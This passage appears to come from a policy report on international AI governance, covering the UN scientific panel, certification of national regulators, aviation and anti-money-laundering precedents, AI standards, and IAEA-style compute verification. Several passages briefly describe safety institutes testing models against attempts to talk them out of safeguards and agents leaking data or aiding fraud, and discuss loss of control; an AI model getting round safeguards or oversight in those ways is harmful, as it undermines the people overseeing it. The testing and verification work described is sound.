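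The lack of sign-off was also a choice. Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, recalls in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that these countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts. Richer countries firmly opposed any way for governments to influence it. The Assembly couldn't agree on detailed principles, so it adopted a vague resolution with no procedure for the panel to settle its own rules. When the members were appointed, Britain asked them to agree on how they would write reports and handle disagreements, and to publish those procedures.

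A panel needs to be independent of companies as well as governments. Oweke points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies. A panel with nobody from industry would know less about frontier systems, but these appointments are awkward for a body whose founders wanted to keep companies from influencing it. Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund gave the panel money or other support. Staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content, which should limit the influence of donors and UN officials.

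The two AI bodies are also not very independent of each other. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the Safety Report for some of its central claims, including the claim that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. A sceptical government can reasonably give their agreement less weight than it would give agreement between two separate bodies.

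### Does shared science produce shared policy?

The climate record gives some support to the idea. The IPCC published its first assessment in 1990, and states adopted a framework convention on climate change in 1992, the Kyoto Protocol in 1997 and the Paris Agreement in 2015. Oweke cites climate and biodiversity as cases where a good balance between science and politics can spur collective action. Yet yearly global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 50% higher than in 1990. They might have risen further without the IPCC, but governments can approve the science line by line and still fail to act on it because they disagree about who should bear the cost. Efforts to protect the ozone layer have been more successful, but there the treaty came before the panel. States agreed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and the expert panel that assesses ozone depletion works under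 that treaty.

The two-leader example from Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside helps show what a panel could change. Suppose the sides are evenly matched and one leader thinks extinction would be 20 times as bad as defeat. Whatever the rival does, that leader does better by building if each project carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, and by holding back if the risk is 10%. A panel that could establish the higher figure would therefore change the decision. But a leader who thinks extinction is only three times as bad as defeat would build at either risk, so the panel's finding would not change that leader's decision.

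Neither AI body has offered such a figure so far, and it is hard to see how either could. Much of the best evidence on frontier AI is inside the companies that build it, whereas climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide in the air without an oil company's cooperation. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. There is also less evidence to draw on. The Preliminary Report lists 386 references, many of them preprints, compared with the 14,000 papers behind the climate assessment. The comparison favors the IPCC, which had years to prepare its assessment while the UN panel had months, but the difference is still very large.

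The panel says governments face an "evidence dilemma". They can act on thin evidence now, or wait for better evidence and risk acting too late. Scientists can describe this choice but can't make it for governments, because it depends on how much a government is willing to give up to avoid a danger that may not exist.

Defenders of the panels can reply that frequent updates and a narrower remit make the problem more manageable. Some evidence supports the point about frequent updates. Bengio's team published two short updates in late 2025, between full editions of the Safety Report, and the UN panel's brief appeared about two months after the Hugging Face breach became public. In February the Safety Report had judged that AI systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control. On a six-year cycle, that judgement might not have been revised until the 2030s.

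The UN panel's briefs come out faster than its annual reports, but Oweke notes that they get less scientific scrutiny. The panel also has no power to demand a company's records, because its mandate is to synthesise existing research. After the brief came out, Guterres encouraged experts from frontier AI companies to engage with the panel, as dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance* reports, but he could do little more than encourage them. The same day, 22 countries declared that AI must remain under human control. The leaders of Finland and Norway had brought the declaration about, and nothing suggests that the brief was the cause.

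The case for a narrower remit is also mixed. Bengio's team can leave aside most disputes about development and culture, while the UN panel has to cover everything from farming to child safety. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, argues that what counts as an opportunity or a risk is itself a political question, however balanced the analysis. China, for example, has asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue. Fewer topics would mean fewer such arguments. But the General Assembly excluded military AI, where the fear of falling behind is probably strongest, so the panel will tell governments nothing about their rivals' autonomous weapons.

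## Who would write common standards, and how would they come to bind companies?

A scientific panel can warn governments that testing before release has become less reliable, but someone else has to decide what companies must do about it. Ho and colleagues gave that job to their Advanced AI Governance Organization, which could include only governments or also companies and civil society. It would have two objectives, weighted according to the problem.

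The first is to spread and align regulation. Common standards would save each national regulator from working out the right rules alone, put some pressure on states that lag behind, and make later agreements easier to negotiate. Companies would also face fewer conflicts between countries' rules.

The second objective is to monitor compliance, which matters most when states have reason to undercut one another. In the mildest version, states report on themselves, as they do under the Paris Agreement on climate change. In a stricter version, the Organization audits each state's laws and perhaps how well the state enforces them. In the strictest, inspectors visit large datacentres. Ho and colleagues expected stricter monitoring to be harder to agree on. They also suggested inducements to join, such as technical help, access to computing power, and restrictions on importing AI from states that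 the Organization had not certified. The most detailed design for an AI regulator relies on such import restrictions.

### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an International AI Organization that would audit governments and normally leave companies to them. They call this jurisdictional certification, because the body certifies a state's regulation of AI and not individual companies or models. It would work in four steps:

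1. The organisation writes minimum standards for AI companies, datacentres and national regulators, in cooperation with regulators and industry. States can add stricter rules and choose their own legal means.
2. It audits each state to find out whether the standards are in its law and whether its regulator can enforce them.
3. It certifies the states that pass, and helps those that ask for it.
4. Member states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to sell those states chips and other inputs.

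The law that binds a company is therefore its own government's. Trager and colleagues outline such a law, with three kinds of licence. The first covers frontier models trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would describe its data, training methods and hardware to the regulator in advance, and the developer or a third party would evaluate the risks. The second covers the companies that train such models, which would have to prove that their systems are secure. The third covers datacentres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips. These datacentres could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers and would have to account for every such chip they bought. The compute figure is a tenth of the EU's threshold and would now probably cover many models well behind the frontier, but Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust it.

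The main reason for auditing states rather than companies is secrecy. An international inspector who examined a frontier company closely enough to judge its safety would also learn how its models work, and could pass that on to a rival. If the company's home regulator examines it instead, that information stays within the country. The international body can then check that the regulator has competent staff and proper powers, but it has to trust the regulator's judgement about a particular model. A government with one national AI champion may be lenient towards it.

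Trager and colleagues also suggest certifying only states that adopt the trade restrictions. Punishing a state that breaks an agreement usually takes political effort, and each government would rather leave it to the others. Under this rule, the penalty would already be in every member's law, so a government would need to make a political effort to avoid enforcing it. They accept that such an agreement would be harder to start, and that the departure of one large market could lead others to leave.

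The scheme covers only civilian AI. It leaves out systems that states build for their armed forces and intelligence services, on the grounds that arms control would take much longer and should not delay civilian rules. This is a sensible way to start, but it excludes the military race that worried Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside most.

### How a state could lose its market

A hypothetical medium-sized country, Arvania, has one large AI company. The company earns $10 billion a year, $6 billion of it in certified states, which also supply its chips. Arvania's parliament copies the international standards into law and sets up a regulator, and the country gets its certificate.

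Two years later the auditors return. The law is still fine, but the regulator has only six engineers, has not visited the company's main datacentre for a year, and approved the latest model based on a summary the company wrote. The auditors report that Arvania cannot enforce its own rules. Trager and colleagues don't set a timetable for fixing this, so suppose Arvania has a year. It could hire more staff, borrow experts from other members, or ask the international organisation to monitor the company on its behalf, a service Trager and colleagues intended mainly for smaller or poorer states. The government does none of this, because the company complains that closer checks would delay its next model.

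Arvania loses its certificate, and every member's import ban applies. The company can no longer sell its model there. A carmaker that used the model to design its brakes can't export the car to other members either, even though it is based in a certified state, so it looks for another supplier. If the members also restrict exports, the company's supply of new chips stops. The company stands to lose $6 billion a year. If proper oversight would cost it $1 billion, Arvania will probably ask for a new audit soon.

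But suppose the company earned 95% of its money at home and in other uncertified states. It would lose only $500 million, less than the cost of oversight. A company in a very large country might be in this position, and so might almost any company while few states have joined. The threat is therefore weakest in the early years and against the biggest states, which include the ones that build frontier AI. Members would also hurt themselves by banning the best model, and some would surely look for exceptions.

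Border controls would also be harder to enforce on AI models than on aircraft, because a model is a file, and anyone can copy one whose developer has published it. A customs officer also cannot tell from a finished car which model helped to design it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods, and point to chain-of-custody systems such as the one the Forest Stewardship Council uses to trace certified timber from the forest to the shop. But timber sellers have a reason to keep these records, since certified timber can fetch a higher price, while a manufacturer with something to hide about its software would have a reason not to.

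World trade law is probably a smaller obstacle. It lets states restrict trade to protect life or essential security, provided they don't discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as a pretext for protectionism. Trager and colleagues think the restrictions they propose would qualify, although they note that lawyers can dispute whether existing trade agreements cover AI.

### What aviation audits achieve

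The closest precedent is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets minimum standards for civil aviation. Its auditors examine how well each state supervises its airlines, airports and air traffic control, and ICAO publishes the scores. According to ICAO's *Safety Audit Results*, a finding of a "significant safety concern" means that the state's oversight is insufficient, not necessarily that an airline is unsafe.

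ICAO cannot ground anyone, so other states impose the penalties for falling short of its standards. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses for itself whether a country meets ICAO standards and can keep that country's airlines out of the United States if it does not. China recognises foreign crew licences only if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's. A state that wants its airlines to fly to the largest markets therefore has little choice but to meet at least some of the standards.

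By January 2025 ICAO had carried out audit activities in nearly every member state. The 187 states covered oversee 99% of international air traffic. But at the end of 2024, states had put into effect an average of 67.71% of what the auditors look for, and nine significant safety concerns in six states remained open, according to ICAO. States scored only 57.14% on resolving known safety problems, 63.07% on surveillance and 63.21% on having qualified technical staff. The average rose to 69.8% in 2025, Aviacionaldia reports, but the same three weaknesses persisted.

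Arvania's regulator lacked these abilities, and they would be at least as hard to maintain for AI. A state can copy a law in a few months, but retaining engineers who could earn far more at the company they inspect is a permanent expense.

States sometimes improve quickly. Nigeria's audit score rose from 70.12% in 2023 to 91.45% in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria*. After ICAO found a serious problem in Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there until the country had resolved it. The chance to provide such help makes auditing states more attractive, since most governments that fail an audit probably lack skills more than goodwill.

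The audits' effect on flight safety is less clear. Trager and colleagues cite a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944, the year governments agreed to create ICAO, to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. But the audit programme is only about 25 years old, as ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024* notes, so it can't explain the earlier progress. Better aircraft must account for much of it. Trager and colleagues attribute much of the direct effect on safety to national regulators, airlines and airports working within ICAO's framework. The aviation record is therefore good evidence that rival states will accept audits of their regulators, but much weaker evidence of how much the audits improve safety.

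Aviation also had an easier political start. Great powers gain little from each other's airliner crashes, and 52 governments negotiated ICAO's founding convention in about a month. With AI, a state might welcome an audit of its rival mainly to learn what the rival's best companies can do.

### Lists that frighten banks

The second model, the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), has much less formal structure but still puts pressure on states. The G7 created it without a treaty in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its assessors examine whether a state's laws match the FATF's 40 recommendations and whether the state's anti-money-laundering system achieves 11 practical outcomes. The FATF can put states with serious gaps on one of two public lists. The grey list is for states that have agreed to fix their problems under closer monitoring, and the black list is for those it considers high risk.

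The FATF asks governments to make banks carry out extra checks on business with black-listed countries and, in the worst cases, to take further countermeasures. It doesn't ask for extra checks on every grey-listed country, but many banks make them anyway, without a formal government requirement. They ask more questions about a payment, take longer to process it, charge more, or drop the customer.

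In a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey-listing by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reduces the capital flowing into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. Some of that drop could reflect the problems that put the country on the list, although they tried to allow for this. States do respond to the pressure. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with the FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. Ho and colleagues add that many states that are not full members adopt the standards because they see them as in their own interest.

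Trager and colleagues concede that it is hard to measure whether money laundering has fallen as a result, because criminals hide it. A state may also pass the right laws to get off the list and then do little to enforce them, which is why the FATF began to assess outcomes as well.

The lists have also drawn criticism because some banks cut off whole countries or types of customer instead of assessing each one, which hurts migrants sending money home and charities working in poor countries. Some governments have used the rules as an excuse to harass charities they dislike. In response to these complaints, the FATF began studying the unintended effects of its standards in 2021, and in 2024 it changed its criteria so that fewer of the poorest countries would face a review for listing.

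Critics also suspect that powerful states escape listing. In 2016 the FATF's assessors gave the United States the lowest grade for its rules on identifying who really owns a company, but the US has never been on the grey list. A partial defence is that listing depends on a country's overall results, and the US did well in other areas. The FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine, yet it did not put Russia on either list.

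An AI list would need companies that are cautious about dealing with listed countries, as banks are. Chipmakers and cloud companies are the obvious candidates, because there are few of them and frontier developers depend on them. But banks are cautious largely because their own regulators can fine them heavily for handling dirty money. Unless chipmakers faced a similar penalty, a public list of badly regulated states might only help them find customers.

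### The standards that already exist

Any new regulator would inherit much existing work. Under most of it, companies are expected to have procedures or to describe what they do, and independent checks are patchy.

| Scheme | What it asks for | Who checks | What happens after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system for AI, with policies, named responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits | A private certification body, if the company hires one | No certificate |
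| European standards for the AI Act | Technical requirements for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants | The maker itself for many systems, an outside body for others | The maker must prove in another way that it meets the law |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Risk assessment, security, reports on models and serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Possible fines for breaking the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
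| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework | Answers to a public questionnaire | Nobody audits the answers | No formal penalty |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nothing from companies; members compare ways of testing models | The members review one another's methods | No formal penalty |

In December 2023, ISO and the IEC published standard 42001, which covers how a company manages AI. A certificate shows that the company has a process for finding and handling risks. The standard does not limit what a model may be able to do, so two companies could both hold the certificate even though one would release a model that the other considered too dangerous.

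In *AI Certification* (2021), Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues found that the AI schemes of the time certified systems, people and organisations but neglected management processes, a gap that ISO/IEC 42001 fills. They also warn of two common failures. A company may become certified without changing what it does, or it may follow the rules faithfully while the scheme fails to achieve its goal. An auditor can catch the first by looking beyond the paperwork. The second is the more serious risk for frontier AI, because a company with well-run processes may still miss a danger that nobody knows how to test for. Cihon and colleagues recommend building certificates around requirements that will last, such as ethics training for developers, and revising the technical parts as AI changes.

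In Europe, a standard can acquire legal force without becoming compulsory. The European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Once the Commission formally accepts a standard, regulators presume that companies that follow it comply with the matching part of the law. A company can comply in another way, but it then has to show that it does, so most will probably follow the standard. The standards are well behind their original schedule, and they address particular uses of AI more than frontier models.

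The EU code of practice, published in July 2025, deals with frontier models directly. Its safety and security chapter applies to providers of models with systemic risk, who already have duties under the AI Act. A company that signs agrees to set out in advance what level of risk it would accept, to send the AI Office a report on each model before release, and to report serious incidents within days. It also agrees to use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company has looked for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception could apply often, because there are few qualified evaluators.

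Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that refuse are still bound by the Act, and the AI Office can demand information, evaluate models itself and require changes. Of the schemes in the table, this is the closest to a common standard that binds frontier companies. It applies to American and Chinese developers if they want to sell in the EU. The EU has much less leverage over a model that a company keeps for its own use outside Europe.

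The G7's reporting framework relies on publicity. In October 2023 G7 leaders agreed a voluntary code of conduct under the Hiroshima AI Process. Developers who follow it test for risks before release, protect their models against theft and watch for misuse afterwards. The OECD turned the code into a questionnaire, which it launched in February 2025, and 20 organisations had answered by that April. Outsiders can use the answers to compare what companies claim to do and hold them to it later. But each company describes its own practices, so one that describes weak testing confidently can look better than a franker company with good testing.

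### Governments that test models together

The network of AI safety institutes comes closest to the shared testing that a regulator would need. Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the EU agreed to form it at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Kenya joined later and is the only African member, and China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. The new name omits "safety" and describes the work fairly accurately, since the members have no joint power to approve or block a model.

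The institutes have run three joint exercises. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on general knowledge, keeping to the facts in a given text, and command of several languages. Seemingly minor differences in how they set up the tests affected the results. This complicates mutual recognition, because one state might pass a model that another would fail, even if both acted in good faith.

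The second exercise tested two openly available models in ten languages, from English and Mandarin to Telugu and Kiswahili, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards. Both people and another AI model judged the answers. The safeguards held up better in some languages than in others, and the AI judge's reliability varied too. A developer that tests only in English could therefore miss failures that people using other languages would run into.

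In July 2025 the members moved on to testing AI agents. One group tested whether agents would leak sensitive information or assist fraud, and another tested their skill at cyberattacks. The organisers mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests, because an agent takes many steps and can fail or succeed for reasons that have little to do with the risk being tested. For instance, an agent might look harmless only because the testers gave it too few attempts.

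This work is slow, but common rules depend on it. The Paris Call of November 2026, in which governments and companies backed independent assessments, would have little effect if the assessors could not agree on how to assess. But the exercises do not oblige any company to take part. Early in the institutes' history, several companies had not given the institutes access to their newest models before release. Meta's head of global affairs said in 2024 that many companies were waiting for Britain and the US to agree on common procedures. It is also unclear whether the network can produce procedures fast enough to keep up with AI.

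### Whose standards would they be?

A company that helps write a standard can fit it to what the company already does, or ask for tests that are too expensive for smaller competitors. The worry is reasonable, because the people who know enough to write standards for frontier AI mostly work for the companies that build it. Trager and colleagues call industry capture "an ever-present concern", and two of the paper's twelve authors worked at Microsoft. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024) describes three layers, with industry standards as the first and both national regulation and international agreements building on them. Under that plan, a bias in those standards would carry through to the other two layers.

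Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in 2025 that more than half the members of the AI committee run by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC came from companies or consultancies. Large companies can more easily afford to send an expert to years of meetings than charities can. Their presence doesn't prove that the resulting standards are weak, since engineers from industry also know which requirements nobody could meet. Rival companies have reason to stop one another from writing rules that suit themselves, but much less reason to oppose a rule that is too lenient on all of them.

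One remedy is to change who votes. The Forest Stewardship Council gives environmental, social and economic interests a chamber each, with equal voting power, so companies can't outvote everyone else. Another remedy is to let industry advise on a standard while an independent body decides who has met it. The EU code works roughly this way. Outside experts led the drafting, companies commented at length, and the AI Office judges compliance. Excluding companies entirely would be worse, because the drafters would have to guess how the systems work.

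The same complaint applies to states. The IAEA's outgoing board gives seats on the next board to the ten members it considers most advanced in atomic technology. Trager and colleagues suggest something similar for AI, because powerful states might otherwise refuse to join, but they also want countries without frontier companies to have a voice. National interests are already visible in the existing network. In 2025 the US Department of Commerce announced that its AI safety institute would defend American technology against burdensome foreign regulation, a role that conflicts with writing neutral world standards.

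Defenders of a smaller founding group can answer that the FATF also began with the G7, and that many other states have since adopted its standards for their own benefit. Common rules give a country with no AI industry some protection that it could never have enforced alone. But under jurisdictional certification, a poor country that disliked the standards could stay out only by accepting trade restrictions on any AI it developed and perhaps on the chips it needed to develop it. The states that wrote the rules would also judge whether its regulator met them.

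## Could an international agency inspect AI development and enforce limits?

In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), three of OpenAI's founders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for efforts to build superintelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The AI agency would oversee any project above a set level of capability, or of resources such as compute, and would inspect these projects itself instead of auditing the governments that regulate them. It could also require audits, test whether systems met safety standards, and limit how widely a company deployed its systems.

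The founders suggested that companies start by voluntarily adopting parts of such a regime, and that individual countries then implement it. The agency would deal with existential risk and leave other questions, such as what an AI may say, to each country. Developers working well below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The founders also suggested that a limit, backed by the new agency, could be set on how much frontier capability grows each year.

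The founders doubted that anyone could stop superintelligence altogether, because each year it costs less to build and more groups are trying. They wrote that stopping it would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might not work. A limit on growth has a similar problem, since it fails if inspectors cannot find the projects that exceed it. The founders wrote that tracking compute and energy use "could go a long way", but they did not say how, and later researchers have spent much of their effort on that question.

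### How nuclear inspections work

The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA checks, known as safeguards, in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. The agency applied safeguards in 190 states in 2024, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. It has a core group of just over 275 inspectors.

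A state first declares to the agency what nuclear material it has and where, and it sends the design of any new facility as soon as it decides to build one. Inspectors can visit during construction to check that the building matches the design.

They then keep accounts of the material. Inspectors count fuel rods and containers, measure what is in them, and compare the results with the operator's records and the state's declared figures, according to NEI Magazine. What a plant had at the start, plus what came in, minus what went out, should equal what it has now. Seals and cameras monitor the material between visits. How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into a bomb. IAEA training slides set a goal of detecting a diversion within one month for material ready for use in a weapon, three months if the same material is still in spent fuel, and twelve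 months if it needs further processing such as enrichment.

The IAEA's routine inspections cover only agreed points in places that hold declared nuclear material. If a state's explanations are inadequate, the agency can ask for a special inspection elsewhere. An Additional Protocol, introduced in 1997, gives inspectors much wider access. According to the IAEA, they can ask about everything from uranium mines to nuclear waste, take environmental samples away from declared sites, and enter any building on a nuclear site, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes only two. But states can decline the protocol because it is a separate agreement. By September 2021, 132 of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's non-nuclear-weapon members had ratified it, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*.

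The International Atomic Energy Agency cannot punish a state that breaks its safeguards agreement. If the agency's board of 35 governments finds a violation, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Any of the Council's five permanent members can veto these measures, and they are the same five states that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

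### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

In the 1980s, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and reported nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running a large secret enrichment programme, partly at the same site. Their accounts of the declared material had been correct, but the rules limited them to the places Iraq had declared. This failure was the main reason for the Additional Protocol.

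Iraq also shows that inspectors can be right and still not be believed. In March 2003, the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded anyway and found no such programme.

Nuclear accounting successfully revealed a discrepancy in North Korea in 1992, when inspectors' plutonium samples did not match the country's declaration and suggested that it had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The International Atomic Energy Agency asked for a special inspection of two sites, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The agency's board reported the country to the UN Security Council, which asked it to reconsider. A deal with the United States froze North Korea's nuclear programme for some years, but the country expelled inspectors in 2002, left the treaty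 in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which treats the IAEA as a model for AI, credits it with uncovering Iran's undeclared enrichment plants in the early 2000s. This slightly overstates the agency's role, because an exiled opposition group had publicly named the plant at Natanz before inspectors went there, and the agency also relied on intelligence from member states. Inspectors then established a great deal about what Iran had done. The agency's board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limits on its nuclear programme. Iran began applying the Additional Protocol provisionally in January 2016, but the United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the protocol in February 2021. In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear facilities.

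These are the hard cases, so they are poor evidence of how many other states have been deterred by inspections. But they show what an AI agency could expect. Inspectors are good at checking what a state declares, but much worse at finding what it hides unless they have wide access and help from intelligence services. The response to a discovery depends on other governments.

### What would replace uranium?

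Most proposals treat advanced AI chips like nuclear material and large datacentres like nuclear plants. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* gives three reasons for focusing on hardware: training needs buildings that use a lot of electricity, so others can detect it; governments can deny people the chips; and the computing operations used in training can be counted, which gives a rough but usable measure of capability. Data and algorithms are much harder to count or withhold.

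The supply of chips is also concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of those chips, and that three firms make the special memory the chips need. An agency could therefore track chips from the factory onward, much as the IAEA tracks uranium through enrichment and fuel fabrication.

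A state would declare its large datacentres and the number and type of chips in each, and its developers would declare their big training runs. Inspectors would check that the chips were there and that developers had used them as claimed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, similarly gives an agency two tasks. It has to verify that declared uses of large-scale compute follow the rules, and that there are no undeclared uses, which is the task inspectors failed at in Iraq.

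The compute used in a training run is the product of four numbers: how many chips it uses, each chip's peak speed, the share of that speed the run achieves, and its length in seconds. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do 989 trillion operations a second at a common level of precision. If a run achieves about 40% of that, each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 3.5 × 10¹⁹ a day. A run of 10²⁶ operations (FLOP), the reporting threshold in the revoked US order, would therefore take about 2.9 million chip-days, or roughly 29,000 chips for 100 days.

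An inspector would work backwards from the chips to estimate the computation used in a training run, and would get a less exact answer. If the inspector knows that 29,000 H100s ran for 100 days, but only that they achieved between 30% and 50% of their peak speed, the total could be anything from 0.7 to 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The inspector could then rule out a run of 10²⁷ FLOP but couldn't tell whether the developer had kept to a limit of 10²⁶.

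A bigger problem is that the limit goes out of date, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP would need only a ninth as much after two years, or about 3,200 chips for 100 days. A developer could then build it without coming near the threshold. The agency could lower the threshold every year, but it would then have to monitor more and more datacentres.

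Limits on AI training would be harder to verify than limits on nuclear material. The IAEA counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, a figure it has used for decades, and inspectors who arrive late can still weigh the plutonium that remains. A chip used for a prohibited training run looks no different afterwards, so an AI agency would need either continuous monitoring or records it could trust.

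### Which checks are ready?

States are unlikely to accept limits they can't check. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that the political feasibility of an AI agreement can depend on whether states can check compliance. So far, governments mostly rely on what companies report. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the EU, the US and the UK have no independent technical way to verify a developer's claims about how much compute it used.

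An agency could use some of the main proposals much sooner than others. The readiness ratings below draw mainly on that review, which covers 20 hardware mechanisms, and on work by Baker and colleagues.

| Check | What it could establish | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns each new chip and where it is | Feasible while few factories make the chips | Chips that companies bought before it began |
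| Reports from cloud providers | How much computing each customer rents | Usable now | Leaves out companies that own their chips |
| Power monitoring | That a large datacentre is running | Usable now, for rough detection | Other heavy computing looks similar |
| On-site inspection | That the chips match the declaration | Possible now, if states grant access | Exposes secrets and needs many inspectors |
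| Rerunning parts of a declared training run | That the developer trained the model as claimed | Needs research | Inspectors need code, data and computers that both sides trust |
| Meters built into chips | How many operations each chip has done | Needs research, then years to spread | No working prototype secure enough against states |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Projects that a state has hidden | Usable with little preparation | Depends on people being willing to talk |

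The easiest checks use information that already exists. Cloud providers record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Software can also guess from power and network use whether a customer is training an AI model. In one set of tests, it was right 95% of the time across ten types of model. But the customers in those tests were not trying to hide anything, and an inspector has to assume that some customers will try.

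The more reliable technical checks are further off. Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate layers of verification: security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each layer could eventually provide meaningful evidence, so a violator would have to defeat all of them at once, but that states could probably get around the three technical layers until much more research is done. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops the related idea of recording the traffic between a datacentre and the outside world. This would give inspectors raw evidence of what the chips were doing, but someone would still have to work out whether that activity was allowed.

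Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspection of datacentres can often substitute for technical tools that don't exist yet. This seems right, and it means that governments could start without waiting for better chips. Relying on inspectors also replaces an engineering problem with a political one, because a state that would accept a sealed meter might refuse to let a rival's engineers walk around its best datacentre.

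Undeclared chips are the weakest point of inspection. Koopmanschap and Barten compared the checks in eight treaty proposals and found that they focused mostly on monitoring known facilities and much less on tracking new chips or finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as the compute needed for a violation falls, since small facilities look much like other buildings. They cite the research group Epoch AI, which used public information to trace about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Intelligence agencies could surely do better, but a list that omits more than a fifth of the chips is a weak basis for a treaty. If every new chip were registered, though, the agency would have to search for old ones only once.

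When an agency starts metering chips may matter as much as how well the meters work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that secure meters on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. If software kept improving at the rate in the earlier calculation for five and a half years, the run that needed 29,000 chips would need about 70. The trend may well slow before then, but if an agency waited for perfect meters, there might be far too many sites to monitor.

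*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using American export controls to test checks that a broader AI agreement might need later. Its proposals include independent audits of whether exporters know who their customers are.

### A draft treaty

The most complete attempt to put all this into legal language comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Unlike OpenAI's founders, who wanted an agency that would let superintelligence go ahead safely, MIRI's researchers want to stop work on it until developers know how to control it, which they think could take decades. They believe building it with current methods would probably end in human extinction, but argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify their treaty.

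The treaty would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Dozens of existing models exceed this limit, which is a tenth of the EU's threshold, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10²⁴. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need advance approval. The developer would submit its code, data and compute estimate for review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to agree in writing. Smaller runs would not need approval.

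Within 120 days, each member would have to move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s into a declared facility, and update its register of these clusters at least every 90 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Scher and colleagues calculate that, on fairly optimistic assumptions about efficiency, such a cluster would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Inspectors and tamper-proof cameras would watch the larger clusters continuously. The IAEA already uses more than 1,400 cameras at nuclear sites. If the agency could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

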